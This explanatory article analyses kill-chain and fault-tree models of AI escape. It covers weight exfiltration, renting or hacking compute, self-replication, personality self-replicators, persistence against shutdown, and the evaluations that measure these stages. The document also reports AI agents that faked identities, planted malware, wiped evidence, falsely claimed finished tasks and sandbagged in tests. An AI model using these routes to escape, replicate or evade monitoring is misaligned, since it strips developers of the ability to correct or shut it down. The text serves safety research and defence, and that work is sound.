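# Kill-chain models of rogue AI replication and weight exfiltration

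## What does it mean for an AI to escape, and why describe it as a chain?

A kill-chain model of AI escape describes, stage by stage, how an AI system might get out of human control and stay out. The usual stages are getting a copy of the system's weights, acquiring computers and money, running more copies, and keeping those copies running when people try to shut them down. Safety researchers borrowed this kind of model from network security, where analysts at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin had used it to study intrusions by human hackers. Each stage gives the defender a chance to stop the attack.

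### Weights, inference, agents and harnesses

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. It requires powerful computers with a copy of the weights, and anyone who has both can run the model. Most users send text to a company's servers, which run the model and send text back. Some developers instead publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

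By itself, a model only turns input into output. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take a series of actions. The connecting software, called the harness, passes the model's output to the tools, feeds the results back to the model, and repeats the cycle. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* that people who talk about "AI" going rogue are referring to one specific type of system.

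An agent can act on computers all over the internet while its weights stay in a single data centre. Each step it takes then requires inference on the developer's machines, so the developer can stop the agent by no longer serving the model. This works only if the model runs on machines the developer controls.

Exfiltration means moving a model's weights out of the systems of the organisation that holds them, without permission. It removes the developer's ability to shut the model down. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer could delete its own copy, close every account and cut the power to its own data centre, and a copy elsewhere would keep running. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, draws the same boundary, with exfiltrated weights running on hardware that the developer does not control. Whoever controls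 that hardware can still shut the model down, but somebody has to find the hardware first.

Redwood Research sorts possible AI catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment, meaning one that runs without the developer's safety measures. This definition can include deployments that humans started. A narrower sense of the term is more useful for discussing escape, namely a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Such a deployment can run outside the developer's systems or inside them. If it is inside, the developer can still shut it down, but may not know it exists. The related term autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It refers to a model's ability to gain resources, run copies of itself and adjust when a plan fails, whether or not the model ever uses that ability.

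### Four events that go by one name

News reports in the summer of 2026 used "escape" and "going rogue" for many different things. The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* (2026) used "escape" for a July break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, applied the same verb to two more cases, in which one agent faked identities to plant malware and another broke into a real website. Fortune (2026) used "going rogue" for tests in which agents created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence. The Fortune article also quotes a critic of this vocabulary, who objected that the agents in a case involving Anthropic were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

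All of this may be worth worrying about, but a reader can't tell from the word "escape" whether the weights were copied elsewhere, which is the fact that matters most for shutting the AI down.

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, offers a better vocabulary that distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. In October 2026, he wrote that breaking in and breaking out had already happened, and called full escape and insider infiltration hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby". He worries that without such distinctions people talk past each other, overreacting in some ways and underreacting in others.

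Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system. Sourbut calls it a fact of life for anything connected to the internet and puts the worldwide damage at trillions of dollars a year, but still judges it largely manageable because defenders keep finding and patching the flaws that attackers use. An AI may break in faster or more often than a human criminal, but the victim faces the same kind of problem.

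Breaking out means leaving a test environment, the walled-off set of computers (often called a sandbox) where testers let an agent act without touching anything real. The agent's activity gets out, though its weights can stay where they were. One incident can easily involve both breaking out and breaking in, and *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) describes that summer's agents as having broken out of evaluations and reached real systems. The developer can end such an episode as long as inference still runs on its machines, but it has to notice the episode first. Verma argues that methods for detecting a loss of control have lagged behind what the systems can do.

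In a full escape, a copy of the model's weights runs on computers outside the developer's control. Kill-chain models of replication are meant to describe this event. Sourbut's running example is the Hugging Face break-in, the most publicised case of the year, but he lists full escape as hypothetical, which implies that he doesn't count the break-in as one.

In insider infiltration, an AI that already works inside an organisation could use its access there for ends that nobody approved. It would not need to leave, so keeping the weights from getting out would not prevent this. Insider infiltration therefore fits poorly into any chain whose early steps are about getting out, which is a reason to treat it separately from full escape, even though the same AI might attempt both.

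### The kill chain of 2011

The phrase "kill chain" comes from the military. US targeting doctrine lists six steps for striking an enemy: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), by the Lockheed Martin analysts Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, explains that the process is called a chain because a deficiency at any step interrupts the whole. A military attacker therefore has to guard against failures in its own operations. The paper applies the model to network intrusions, where the intruder carries out the steps and the defender tries to interrupt them.

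They had a particular kind of intruder in mind: well-resourced, trained groups that run campaigns over several years to steal economic or national-security information. Conventional incident response, they complained, began only after a break-in had succeeded, and it assumed that the cause was a flaw someone could fix. They proposed to treat an intrusion as a progression through seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the intruder selects and researches a target.
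2. Weaponization: the intruder prepares malicious code for delivery, often inside an ordinary-looking document.
3. Delivery: the code reaches the target, for example by email.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, usually by way of a software flaw or a deceived user.
5. Installation: the intruder gains a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: the compromised machine opens a channel back to the intruder.
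7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what it came to do, which is typically to exfiltrate data.

The central claim is that an intruder has to get through every stage, so "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary". Hutchins and colleagues inferred that persistent intruders have no inherent advantage over defenders, contrary to the conventional wisdom that an attacker needs to succeed only once. They also set out a grid of the seven stages against six kinds of response (detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive, destroy), so that a company could see at which stages it had no defence.

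Their evidence is a case from March 2009, in which one group made three attempts on Lockheed Martin within three weeks. The first two, on consecutive days, relied on a flaw that Adobe had documented but not yet patched. The third relied on a flaw in PowerPoint that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about. The defenders still blocked it at the delivery stage, because they recognised an internet address and a piece of malware that the group had reused from its earlier attempts. On the conventional view, the unknown flaw should have been enough for the group to get in.

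This is one company's account of its own success against one group. Breaking the chain stopped one attempt, but the intruders came back twice, a qualification that later users of the model tend to need. The company eventually defeated them because they reused tools, which it explained by saying that rebuilding everything each time would take too many resources. A case from 2009 cannot show whether an AI would be under the same pressure to repeat itself.

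The two kinds of chain also differ in scale. Lockheed Martin's chain ends with exfiltration, but in a model of AI replication the exfiltration of weights comes near the beginning, and the AI still has to get computers and money, copy itself and survive. A complete seven-stage intrusion could therefore fit inside a single early link of the replication chain.

### Chains and trees

A chain has one route from start to finish, but many failures can happen in several ways. For these, safety engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its causes. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s for a missile launch system, and the nuclear and aerospace industries adopted it. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes the tree as a model of the parallel and sequential combinations of faults that lead to an undesired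 event.

A fault tree has the unwanted event at the top, its immediate causes below it, and the causes of those below them, down to whatever level of detail the analyst needs. Gates join the levels, and *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines the two main types. The event above an OR gate occurs if any one of the gate's inputs does, and an AND gate requires all of them.

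One of their examples is a doorbell that fails to ring when somebody presses the button. The switch may not make contact, the bell unit may be broken, the battery may be low, or a wire may have come loose. Any one of these faults will silence the bell, so an OR gate joins them. We can extend the example by adding a knocker to the door. A visitor then goes unheard only if the bell fails and nobody hears the knocking, so an AND gate joins those two events. The knocker is worth having because it protects against all the bell's faults, including ones that nobody has thought of.

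When the unwanted event is an AI's escape, the AI's successes take the place of the faults. The defender needs to prevent only one of the inputs to an AND gate, but all of the inputs to an OR gate. Vesely and colleagues also describe a "priority" AND gate, whose output occurs only if all the inputs occur in a set order, though they add that engineers seldom need to insist on the order in practice. A kill chain is a tree with one such gate and no alternatives beneath it.

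A little arithmetic shows how much the alternatives matter. The chance of getting through a chain is the product of the chances at each stage:

P(escape) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here each p is the chance that the AI passes that stage, given that it has passed all the earlier ones. With four stages at an invented 50% each, the chance of escape is about 6%, and blocking any stage completely reduces it to zero. If the first stage instead has two independent ways through, each with a 50% chance of working, the chance of passing that stage rises to 75% and the chance of escape to about 9%. Closing one of the two ways only brings the chance of escape back to 6%, whereas in a real chain, where each stage has a single way through, closing one would reduce it to zero.

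The condition in that definition ("given that the AI has passed all the earlier ones") matters because what happens at one stage can change the odds at the next. Vesely and colleagues warn that a first failure can change the system in which the second takes place, for instance by switching on a standby unit. Similarly, an escaping AI that had obtained money would find it easier to rent computers, while a theft that set off an alarm would make every later stage harder. Multiplying success rates that testers measured separately could therefore make the overall chance of escape look too high or too low.

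The first stage of an escape is the obvious place for an OR gate. An AI might exfiltrate its own weights, a human might steal them, or the developer might already have published them. If the weights were published, the stage is complete before anything has gone wrong, and data centre security makes no difference for that model.

### What a staged model is for

The stages help with two questions: what must an AI be able to do in order to escape, and where can people stop it?

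Testers measure ability with component tests, which examine one stage on its own, and end-to-end tests, which require a single run to complete every stage in scope and so also catch failures between stages. A common measure, pass@10, is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. It suits situations where the AI can fail without consequence, but it overstates the chance of success for an AI whose first failed attempt would alert its developer.

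To stop an escape, defenders can look for choke points, which are stages that every route must pass through and that they can block. One candidate is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a bank, exchange or cloud provider verifies a customer's identity before serving them. Whether this is a choke point depends on whether an AI could get money and computers without passing such a check.

The stage that is hardest for an AI is not necessarily the best place to stop it, because that stage may be easy for a human accomplice. For example, a model that cannot steal its own weights does not need to if someone else has already copied them.

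## Which stages do the published models name, and where do they differ?

In all the published breakdowns of AI replication, a copy of an AI starts running on a computer that nobody meant it to use. The breakdowns differ on what has to happen before and after that, starting with whether theft of the weights is a stage.

### METR's four abilities

METR's term ARA came with a list. According to Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, an AI system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

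1. make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
2. use money or other resources to get more computing power;
3. install its own weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself;
4. recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left exfiltration out of their threshold so that it would still put a limit on the risk if the weights leaked or were stolen. Suppose the threshold included exfiltration, and a model failed that item but passed the other four. Its developer could truthfully report that the model fell short, but if someone then stole the weights, the model could begin to replicate without any new abilities. The researchers also note that whoever took the weights could train the model further and bring out abilities that the developer's own agents had never shown.

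Because of this choice, a model can meet the ARA threshold without being able to exfiltrate its own weights. The threshold covers only whether the model could support itself and multiply once it had access to its weights. METR cared about this ability because multiplication makes every other risk harder to estimate. An assessor would have to consider what the system might do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies.

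Agents in 2023 often failed to open accounts with online services, so METR's testers also gave them working credentials for most tasks. Otherwise, a dozen tasks might all have measured the ability to open an account, hiding how agents handled the other obstacles.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) divides autonomous replication into exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to an outside server, and adaptation to the environment it finds there. An AI that could earn money, rent servers and install itself on them, but could not get its weights past its developer's security, would meet METR's threshold but not the exfiltration part of this definition.

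METR's 2023 list has no item for surviving attempts at shutdown, although the ability to change strategy would help with this. In 2024 METR published its rogue replication threat model (a threat model describes who or what might cause harm, and how). *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as defining a separate class of threat, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites METR's 2024 work for the claim that replication lets AI systems operate beyond human control and oversight. Going by these descriptions, METR's 2024 definition of the threat includes evading shutdown.

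### AISI's tree

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, included both theft and survival when it designed its replication tests in 2025. AISI's *RepliBench* rests on a modified fault tree, with autonomous replication at the top and four required capabilities beneath it:

- obtaining weights: extracting the model's own weights from a controlled environment;
- replicating onto compute: deploying the model on new systems;
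- obtaining resources: getting the money or computing power to run new copies;
- persistence: keeping access to the new computers, and staying out of human control for extended periods.

AISI divided each of these into pieces small enough to test, which produced 20 families of tasks. Fooling a KYC check, for example, comes under resources, because an AI that cannot do it has trouble using the ordinary financial system.

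AISI's resources branch covers METR's first two abilities, making money and turning it into computing power. Its branch for replicating onto compute roughly matches METR's third ability. AISI adds branches for weights and persistence. Its tree has no separate branch for METR's fourth ability, changing a strategy that fails, which matters for an objection discussed below.

AISI argues that a model that cannot perform all the component tasks in the tree probably cannot replicate by itself. A developer could use such a result in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to release, to argue that the model is unable to do the harm. AISI does not claim that a model that passes every component test can replicate from end to end.

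The models also differ on how replication relates to persistence. AISI treats persistence as one requirement for replication, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists replication as one way to achieve persistence, which it takes to mean continuing to operate despite attempts at shutdown. The report's other example is offensive capability, used to deter or prevent people from regaining control. An AI that could protect a single copy well enough would therefore be persistent in the report's sense without ever replicating.

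*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, uses a broader definition of both the first and last stages. Its power-seeking agent escapes the developer through self-exfiltration, model theft or scheming, then accumulates computing power, labour, finance, energy and physical infrastructure. The escape stage is an OR gate of the kind described earlier, and one of its inputs is theft by a human. The resources accumulated afterwards go far beyond what an AI needs to keep running.

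### Computers taken by hacking

Renting computers costs money, and a provider may ask for identification. In 2026, two groups studied how an AI could avoid both obstacles by breaking into other people's machines and running on them.

Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research separate propensity (whether an AI would try to replicate) from capability (whether it would succeed if it tried), and they measure only capability. They split capability into hacking and copying. The agent must copy the weights, the harness, and the prompts that give it instructions, and the copy must start running inference on the new machine. Their experiments track eight milestones, four for the break-in and four for the copy, and a run counts as a success when the new copy answers requests. Chain replication, their stricter criterion, requires the new copy to attack another machine and repeat the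 process.

This list is much shorter than AISI's. It has no separate stage for money, because the hacking supplies the computers, and no milestone for surviving removal. The experimenters also told each agent which machine to attack. Air and colleagues suspect that finding suitable machines would be the main bottleneck outside a laboratory, since few servers on the internet are both vulnerable and equipped with the specialised processors that the models need. Each target had one simple flaw and none of a real company's layered defences. The commercial models in the study, Claude and GPT, could not transfer their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. That tests whether Claude can set up a model on a hacked machine, which it would need to do to copy itself, but not whether it can steal its own weights.

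Anthropic looked at humbler machines. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied whether small models could spread through cheap internet-connected devices such as Android TV boxes. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), reports the study's four steps:

1. finding targets;
2. gaining the right to run code on them;
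3. setting up inference;
4. spreading on from there.

It describes the third step, getting a model to run on unfamiliar hardware, as the main obstacle to automation. Even human programmers find this step frustrating, whereas AI systems had already done well at the first two in earlier security tests.

Exfiltration is absent here for a different reason than in METR's list. Zhou and Freeman point out that an AI of this kind could carry its weights along or download them again from a public site, so it would not need to steal them. They call their evaluations simplified, and a Reuters report, published by Deccan Chronicle as *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), says the tests left out some security steps. The results are therefore better evidence of whether an AI can string the steps together than of whether it could get past a well-defended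 device.

The fourth step also turns the chain into a loop, and loops follow different arithmetic. What matters is the average number of new working copies that each copy produces before somebody removes it:

R = (targets tried) × (chance of success at each)

In an invented example, a copy that tries 20 targets and succeeds at 10% of them leaves two successors. The population then doubles with each generation, although a 10% success rate would look reassuring in a one-off attempt. If defenders cut the rate to 4%, each copy leaves 0.8 successors on average and the population dies out. Defenders can therefore stop the spread without blocking any stage completely. 华尔街见闻 lists getting the average below one successor per copy among the defences that the researchers suggest.

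### The breakdowns compared

The table sets the breakdowns side by side. Dashes mark points on which the later descriptions of METR's 2024 work give no detail.

| Breakdown | What starts the chain | Stages it names | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR 2023 (Kinniment and colleagues) | Weights that the AI can already use, for instance after a leak or theft | Making money; getting computing power; installing weights and harness; changing a failing strategy | Exfiltration; surviving shutdown |
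| METR 2024, as Air and colleagues describe it | – | Acquiring resources; evading shutdown | – |
| AISI | An AI whose weights are in a controlled environment | Obtaining weights; replicating onto compute; obtaining resources; persistence | Proof that an AI can combine the parts in one run |
| Palisade (Air and colleagues) | A human instruction to an agent that has a set of weights at hand | Hacking; copying prompts, weights and harness; starting inference | Finding targets; layered defences; theft from a developer; surviving removal |
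| Anthropic (Zhou and Freeman, steps from 华尔街见闻) | An agent that researchers place on a first device | Finding targets; gaining the right to run code; setting up inference; spreading on | Exfiltration; money; some security steps |
| *Signals in the Noise* | Self-exfiltration, model theft or scheming | Escaping the developer's control; accumulating resources | A separate stage for copying or for surviving shutdown |

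Much of the disagreement comes from where each group starts the chain (second column). AISI starts with a model that its developer still guards, so its tree needs a branch for getting the weights out. Palisade and Anthropic start with the weights already available, and the AI gets computers to run on by breaking into them, whereas in METR's version it pays for them. Because the starting points differ, and "self-replication" in a headline could refer to any row, readers should check where each group starts before comparing results.

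### Routes that skip stages

An AI built on an open-weight model can skip the theft. In most successful runs, Palisade's agents copied the weights from the machine they started on, but in some they noticed that the model was available on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there, without anyone suggesting it. A closed model's weights aren't available to download. Air and colleagues note that a rogue frontier system would need to exfiltrate or recreate its weights and might then need specialised hardware to run them, although it might also make do with a smaller substitute model.

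A rogue deployment inside the developer skips other stages. The AI needs no outside computers or income, because the weights and the machines to run them are already in the data centre and the developer pays for the electricity. It still has to go unnoticed. Such a deployment is close to what Sourbut called insider infiltration. According to Robert Wiblin, METR concluded in 2026 that AI models could start "minimal rogue deployments" at all four companies it studied.

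In the third route, an agent copies itself without copying any model weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post from March 2026, considers agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gained a large following early that year. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another by recording things like its character and instructions. For its thinking, the agent calls a language model over the internet. It can copy itself by putting those files on another server and getting the framework to run there. By the post's estimate, the files are less than a millionth of the size of a weights file, even with the agent's history and to-do lists included.

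The author regards the technical side as trivial for current models. Getting money is harder, though free hosting might do for a while, and a careless owner might have left the agent a means of payment. The agent also depends on outside companies. The hosting company can close its server, a payment company can cut off its funds, and the company that provides its model can refuse to serve it. An agent with its own weights avoids the last of these risks. The author therefore expects less harm from personality self-replicators than from models that copy their weights, and compares personality self-replicators to computer viruses, which are costly and hard to eradicate but don't threaten civilisation. The author also expects them to arrive sooner, because they require less capable AI.

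The protection from this dependence may not last, because such an agent can switch to another provider or to an open-weight model that no provider controls. When the post appeared, its author thought that only the most sophisticated models could run these agents for long, so a few companies could stop them. Those companies lose that ability as open-weight models improve.

A later note on the post credits AISI's *RepliBench* with describing this case first, under the label "API only" (an API is the interface through which outside software uses a company's model). The post's author found AISI's tests useful for this case because they score the handling of weights separately. With a tree of separate scores, someone assessing a route without weights can remove the weights branch and keep the rest, whereas a single pass rate for the complete chain would not measure that route.

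The definition of a copy also becomes less clear. METR says an AI has replicated when it installs its own weights and harness. An OpenClaw agent has been copied if the same text files direct a new instance, even on a different company's model. Claude installing Qwen on a hacked machine meets neither definition, unless Claude's instructions are what matters and Qwen can follow them well enough to continue. Defenders would look for very large file transfers if a copy requires the weights, but for a few pages of ordinary-looking text if it requires only the instructions.

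### Does an adversary follow a sequence?

The objection to a numbered list of stages is that a capable agent doesn't work through it from top to bottom. When one approach fails, the agent tries another, as METR's fourth ability requires. A numbered list makes defenders more likely to expect a fixed sequence and to put their effort into the step that looks hardest.

Some agents in Palisade's experiments skipped a stage. Air and colleagues scored every run against a fixed sequence of milestones, in which an agent first logs in to the target machine and then gains full control of it. Of the 114 agents run against their second target, 90 logged in and 107 gained full control. At least 17 agents therefore gained full control without logging in, because the flaw in that target gave them a more direct way in. This makes the success rate from the first milestone to the second 119%. The formula for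 a chain multiplies such rates, and it makes no sense when one of them exceeds 100%. A defender who had guarded only the log-in would have missed those 17 agents.

An agent that can change its plan is also more likely to get through a given stage. The earlier calculation for a stage with two ways through assumes that the agent tries the second when the first fails. The ability to adapt therefore affects the chance of success at every stage, rather than being a further stage at the end of the list. This may explain why METR's fourth item looks so different from the other three.

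Defenders of staged models can fairly reply that the stages in these documents are requirements that can be met in any order. For example, an AI that hacks into new computers before it has any money has still met the requirement for resources. METR asks whether a system can do "all of the following", and AISI's argument is about what a model cannot do without. Vesely and colleagues had already noted that engineers seldom need to specify the order of inputs in a fault tree.

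Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, drop the sequence altogether. They score a model on misaligned motive (M), harm-enabling capability (C) and evasion of monitoring (E), and multiply the three:

loss-of-control score = M × C × E

The score is the product of three factors, so their order doesn't matter and a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. Across 13 models, the score had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the models completed a harmful objective and got past a monitor in 400 simulated cases. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57. This is decent evidence that the three factors matter together, but weaker evidence for multiplying them, since adding the three scores might track the failures too. Some agreement was also to be expected because Huang and colleagues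 built each scenario out of one aspect of each factor. Their framework covers loss of control in general and does not single out replication.

Uuk and colleagues assess eight properties, including autonomous replication, but are more cautious and decline to combine the results into an overall estimate. They explain that the literature treats these properties as necessary contributors without showing that together they would be enough, and that "no validated model specifies how they combine".

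The reply succeeds only if the requirements hold on every route, and several of the listed ones do not. An AI with open weights doesn't need to exfiltrate them, an OpenClaw agent doesn't carry any weights, and an AI that steals its computers doesn't need to pass a KYC check. The remaining requirements are quite general: the AI needs something to copy, a machine to put it on, a source of inference, and a way to avoid removal. Every plan has to meet these, but no defender can block them directly, because none controls all the world's computers. In practice, a defender has to secure specific points, such as one developer's data centre or one cloud provider's sign-up page, and each of these measures blocks only one of several ways to meet a requirement.

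## How well do AI systems do on single stages?

In 2023, AI agents failed at most of what replication would require. Kinniment and colleagues at METR built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave each the same 12 tasks. Nine of the 48 runs succeeded, all on four of the simplest tasks: finding a password in a file system, looking up a fact on Wikipedia, listing the BBC's most-read articles, and placing a phone call through an online service.

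Agents did badly on the tasks that most resembled replication. None set up a usable Bitcoin wallet or got an open-weight model running on a rented server. In one task, the agent had to make sure its own harness would restart after a crash. While checking its work, an agent tried to shut down what it took to be the harness, and it would have ended its own run if the testers hadn't put a stand-in there. Other agents kept repeating the same failed step, made up results, or blamed their log-in details for failures caused by mistakes in their own code.

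Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks that they considered easier than ARA, so that a system capable of ARA could probably do most or all of them. They concluded that their four agents were far from being capable of ARA. They also warned that the results could not rule out ARA in the next generation of models, meaning roughly a hundredfold increase in effective computing power. A better harness or some further training might also make a large difference. They had already seen further training make a small difference. The released version of GPT-4 completed a few tasks that a pre-release version could not, although OpenAI's training in between was meant to make it more helpful and less harmful, not better at replicating.

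### RepliBench

AISI tested far more of the chain in 2025. RepliBench has 86 tasks in its 20 families, and the agents attempted them in a sandbox, with simulated versions of outside services where possible. An agent that had to open an account with a cloud provider, for instance, dealt with an imitation of the provider's email and text-message checks. (AISI's blog post counts 65 tasks in one place and 86 in another, and seven models where AISI's abstract for the full paper counts five. The abstract also has 86 tasks, which is probably the right number.)

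The best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released early that year. It scored above 50% on pass@10 in 15 of the 20 families. When AISI counted only the hardest version of each family, the model scored above 50% in nine.

Models did best where they had a well-defined interface. They navigated cloud providers' websites, chose suitably sized machines and handled cryptocurrency payments. They also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They could exfiltrate model weights under simple security but struggled against more realistic defences. They also struggled to set up agents that would keep running for a long time without help.

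Every model failed the simulated KYC check, which required faking identity documents. AISI did not expect that to last, because better image generators had come out since it ran the tests. Failures from early 2025 are weak evidence about late-2026 models, especially on this task.

### What a pass@10 above 50% means

Suppose that a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten succeeds is then

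pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If a model succeeds on 7% of its attempts at a task, all ten attempts fail about 48% of the time, so its pass@10 is about 52%, which is above the 50% mark. AISI wrote that the latest models "can reliably succeed at many of the core subtasks". They may well have been reliable on some tasks, but a pass@10 above 50% is not enough to show it.

The effect of allowing repeated attempts compounds over several stages. In a hypothetical plan with four stages, each with a 7% chance of success per attempt, an AI that gets ten attempts at each stage completes the plan about 7% of the time. With only one attempt at each stage, it completes the plan about once in 42,000 tries.

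A real attempt would probably fall somewhere between these cases, because some failures go unnoticed and others don't. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt gives the AI away. Each attempt ends in success with probability p or in discovery with probability d(1 − p), and otherwise the AI tries again. If it can go on for as long as nobody notices, its chance of succeeding before anyone does is

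p ÷ (p + d(1 − p))

For a task with a 7% success rate per attempt, this gives:

| Chance that a failure gives the AI away | Chance of succeeding before discovery |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 20% | 27% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 100% | 7% |

If a defender notices one in five failures, the AI's chance of success falls from 100% to about 25%, even though the task itself is no harder.

Which row applies depends on the stage. An AI rejected by one cloud provider can try another with little lost, but a clumsy attempt to move weights out of a developer's data centre might set off an alarm. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. If a model fails because it entirely lacks a necessary skill, retrying doesn't help.

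### Results since RepliBench

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracked 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models had passed 60%. These figures are average success rates over ten repeats, so 60% here is a stronger result than 60% on the earlier pass@10 measure, which counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds.

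The five best models in the third quarter of 2025 did well at getting computing power and money, but worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where an AI would have to complete several actions in a row without anyone noticing. An average over 11 evaluations could also hide complete failures, since a model that always succeeded at seven and never at the other four would score 64%.

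AISI does not seem to have published newer scores for each stage, but other groups have tested parts of the chain. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, tested eight frontier models on five tasks each. The models completed 26 of the 40 model-task combinations, or 65%. This is close to AISI's 60%, though the tasks differ and the agreement may be chance. None of the models got beyond level 2 on the benchmark's scales for replication and persistence.

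All four of METR's agents failed to get a model running on a new machine in 2023, but this has become much easier for AI. Zhou and Freeman found in October 2026 that a small model, with nine billion weights, could get inference running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them.

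Tests of persistence have also become more demanding. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests whether agents copy themselves while doing an ordinary job, keeping a service running as demand for it changes. In a newer version, an automatic process periodically shuts down part of what is running. These tests measure willingness and ability together, so an agent that makes no copies may be unable to make them or may have found a better way to do the job.

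The developers' own reports add little. In the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the assessment under the company's risk policy covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and alignment, but has no separate result for replication.

METR, which started this line of testing, now relies on a much more general measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. In November 2025, METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its deliberately aggressive projection for April 2026 was about 13 and a half hours, and it believed most projections of this kind would stay below 20 hours, which it considered too short for rogue replication. One of its examples of a task longer than 20 hours was setting up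 inference that survives hardware failures, which an AI would presumably need for a lasting deployment.

METR's other reason was that agents did worse in the real world than on benchmarks. Some agents that could solve hour-long programming problems still made "catastrophic errors" when stocking a vending machine or organising a party. Hiding from the police and fraud investigators would be harder for an AI than either of those tasks.

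METR's assurance covered only the following six months, so it doesn't extend to the models of late 2026, and METR added that it could not rule out a break in the trend. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Even a time horizon well above 20 hours would not by itself show that a model could replicate, because METR had judged only that a shorter one was not enough.

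### What a component test can prove

A failed component test can be more informative than a passed one. If every route to replication goes through a certain stage, an AI cannot replicate more often than it completes that stage. For a chain of n necessary stages,

P(whole chain) ≤ the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

where each p is the chance of passing the stage with as many retries as the AI would really get. An AI that passes one necessary stage 1% of the time has at most a 1% chance overall, even if it is perfect at everything else. A safety case based on inability depends on this. It doesn't require anyone to know how the stages interact, only that the AI can't do without the one it fails.

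That last condition is hard to meet. AISI took the failures on the KYC check to mean that models would face significant barriers to using traditional finance without human help. But the same models could handle cryptocurrency, so those failures are poor evidence of what an AI could do without a bank. Component tests can rule out replication only if models fail on every route, and the tests would miss any route that nobody has thought of.

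Even when an AI does well on every stage, its chance of completing the whole chain is much less certain. Suppose it passes each of four stages 90% of the time. It then completes the chain 66% of the time if its failures are independent, 90% if they all fall in the same runs, and 60% if no two ever occur in the same run. That range is narrow enough to be useful, but with 20 components at 90% each, the chance is 12% if failures are independent and could be anywhere from zero to 90% if they are not.

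Even these ranges are based on the assumption that a stage is no harder during an escape than in a test. In a component test, the agent usually starts on a prepared machine with the right files. An AI halfway through an escape would have to work with whatever its earlier steps had left behind, including any mistakes. A test may also be harder in some ways, for example if its rules forbid a shortcut that would work in a real escape.

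### Failures that don't show inability

Failure on a task is evidence of safety only if the AI tried to do it and was unable to. AISI found several cases in RepliBench where this was doubtful. Some models reported that they had finished a task when they had done nothing. Some noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, some skipped subtasks that looked ethically dubious, and others ended their runs early despite instructions not to. A success rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases from inability.

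In 2023, METR overrode its agents' refusals because it wanted to know what the agents could do, not what they were inclined to do. In one run, the agent had to obtain a consenting student's password by deception, and staff overrode ten refusals, about 6% of the agent's actions. This seems the right choice for a test of replication. Training a model to refuse creates a real obstacle while its developer controls it, but AISI notes that people who have the weights can remove that training cheaply. A safety case that depended on refusals would therefore fail once the weights leaked.

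A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has confirmed that models can do this when told to. It then searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no sign of unprompted sandbagging, although in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. AISI used an automated monitor to check the models' written reasoning for intent to sandbag, and acknowledges that a model could have sandbagged in ways the monitor can't detect. Its detection methods were also less accurate on a more complex task with a larger model, perhaps because honest mistakes are more common on difficult tasks and look much like sandbagging.

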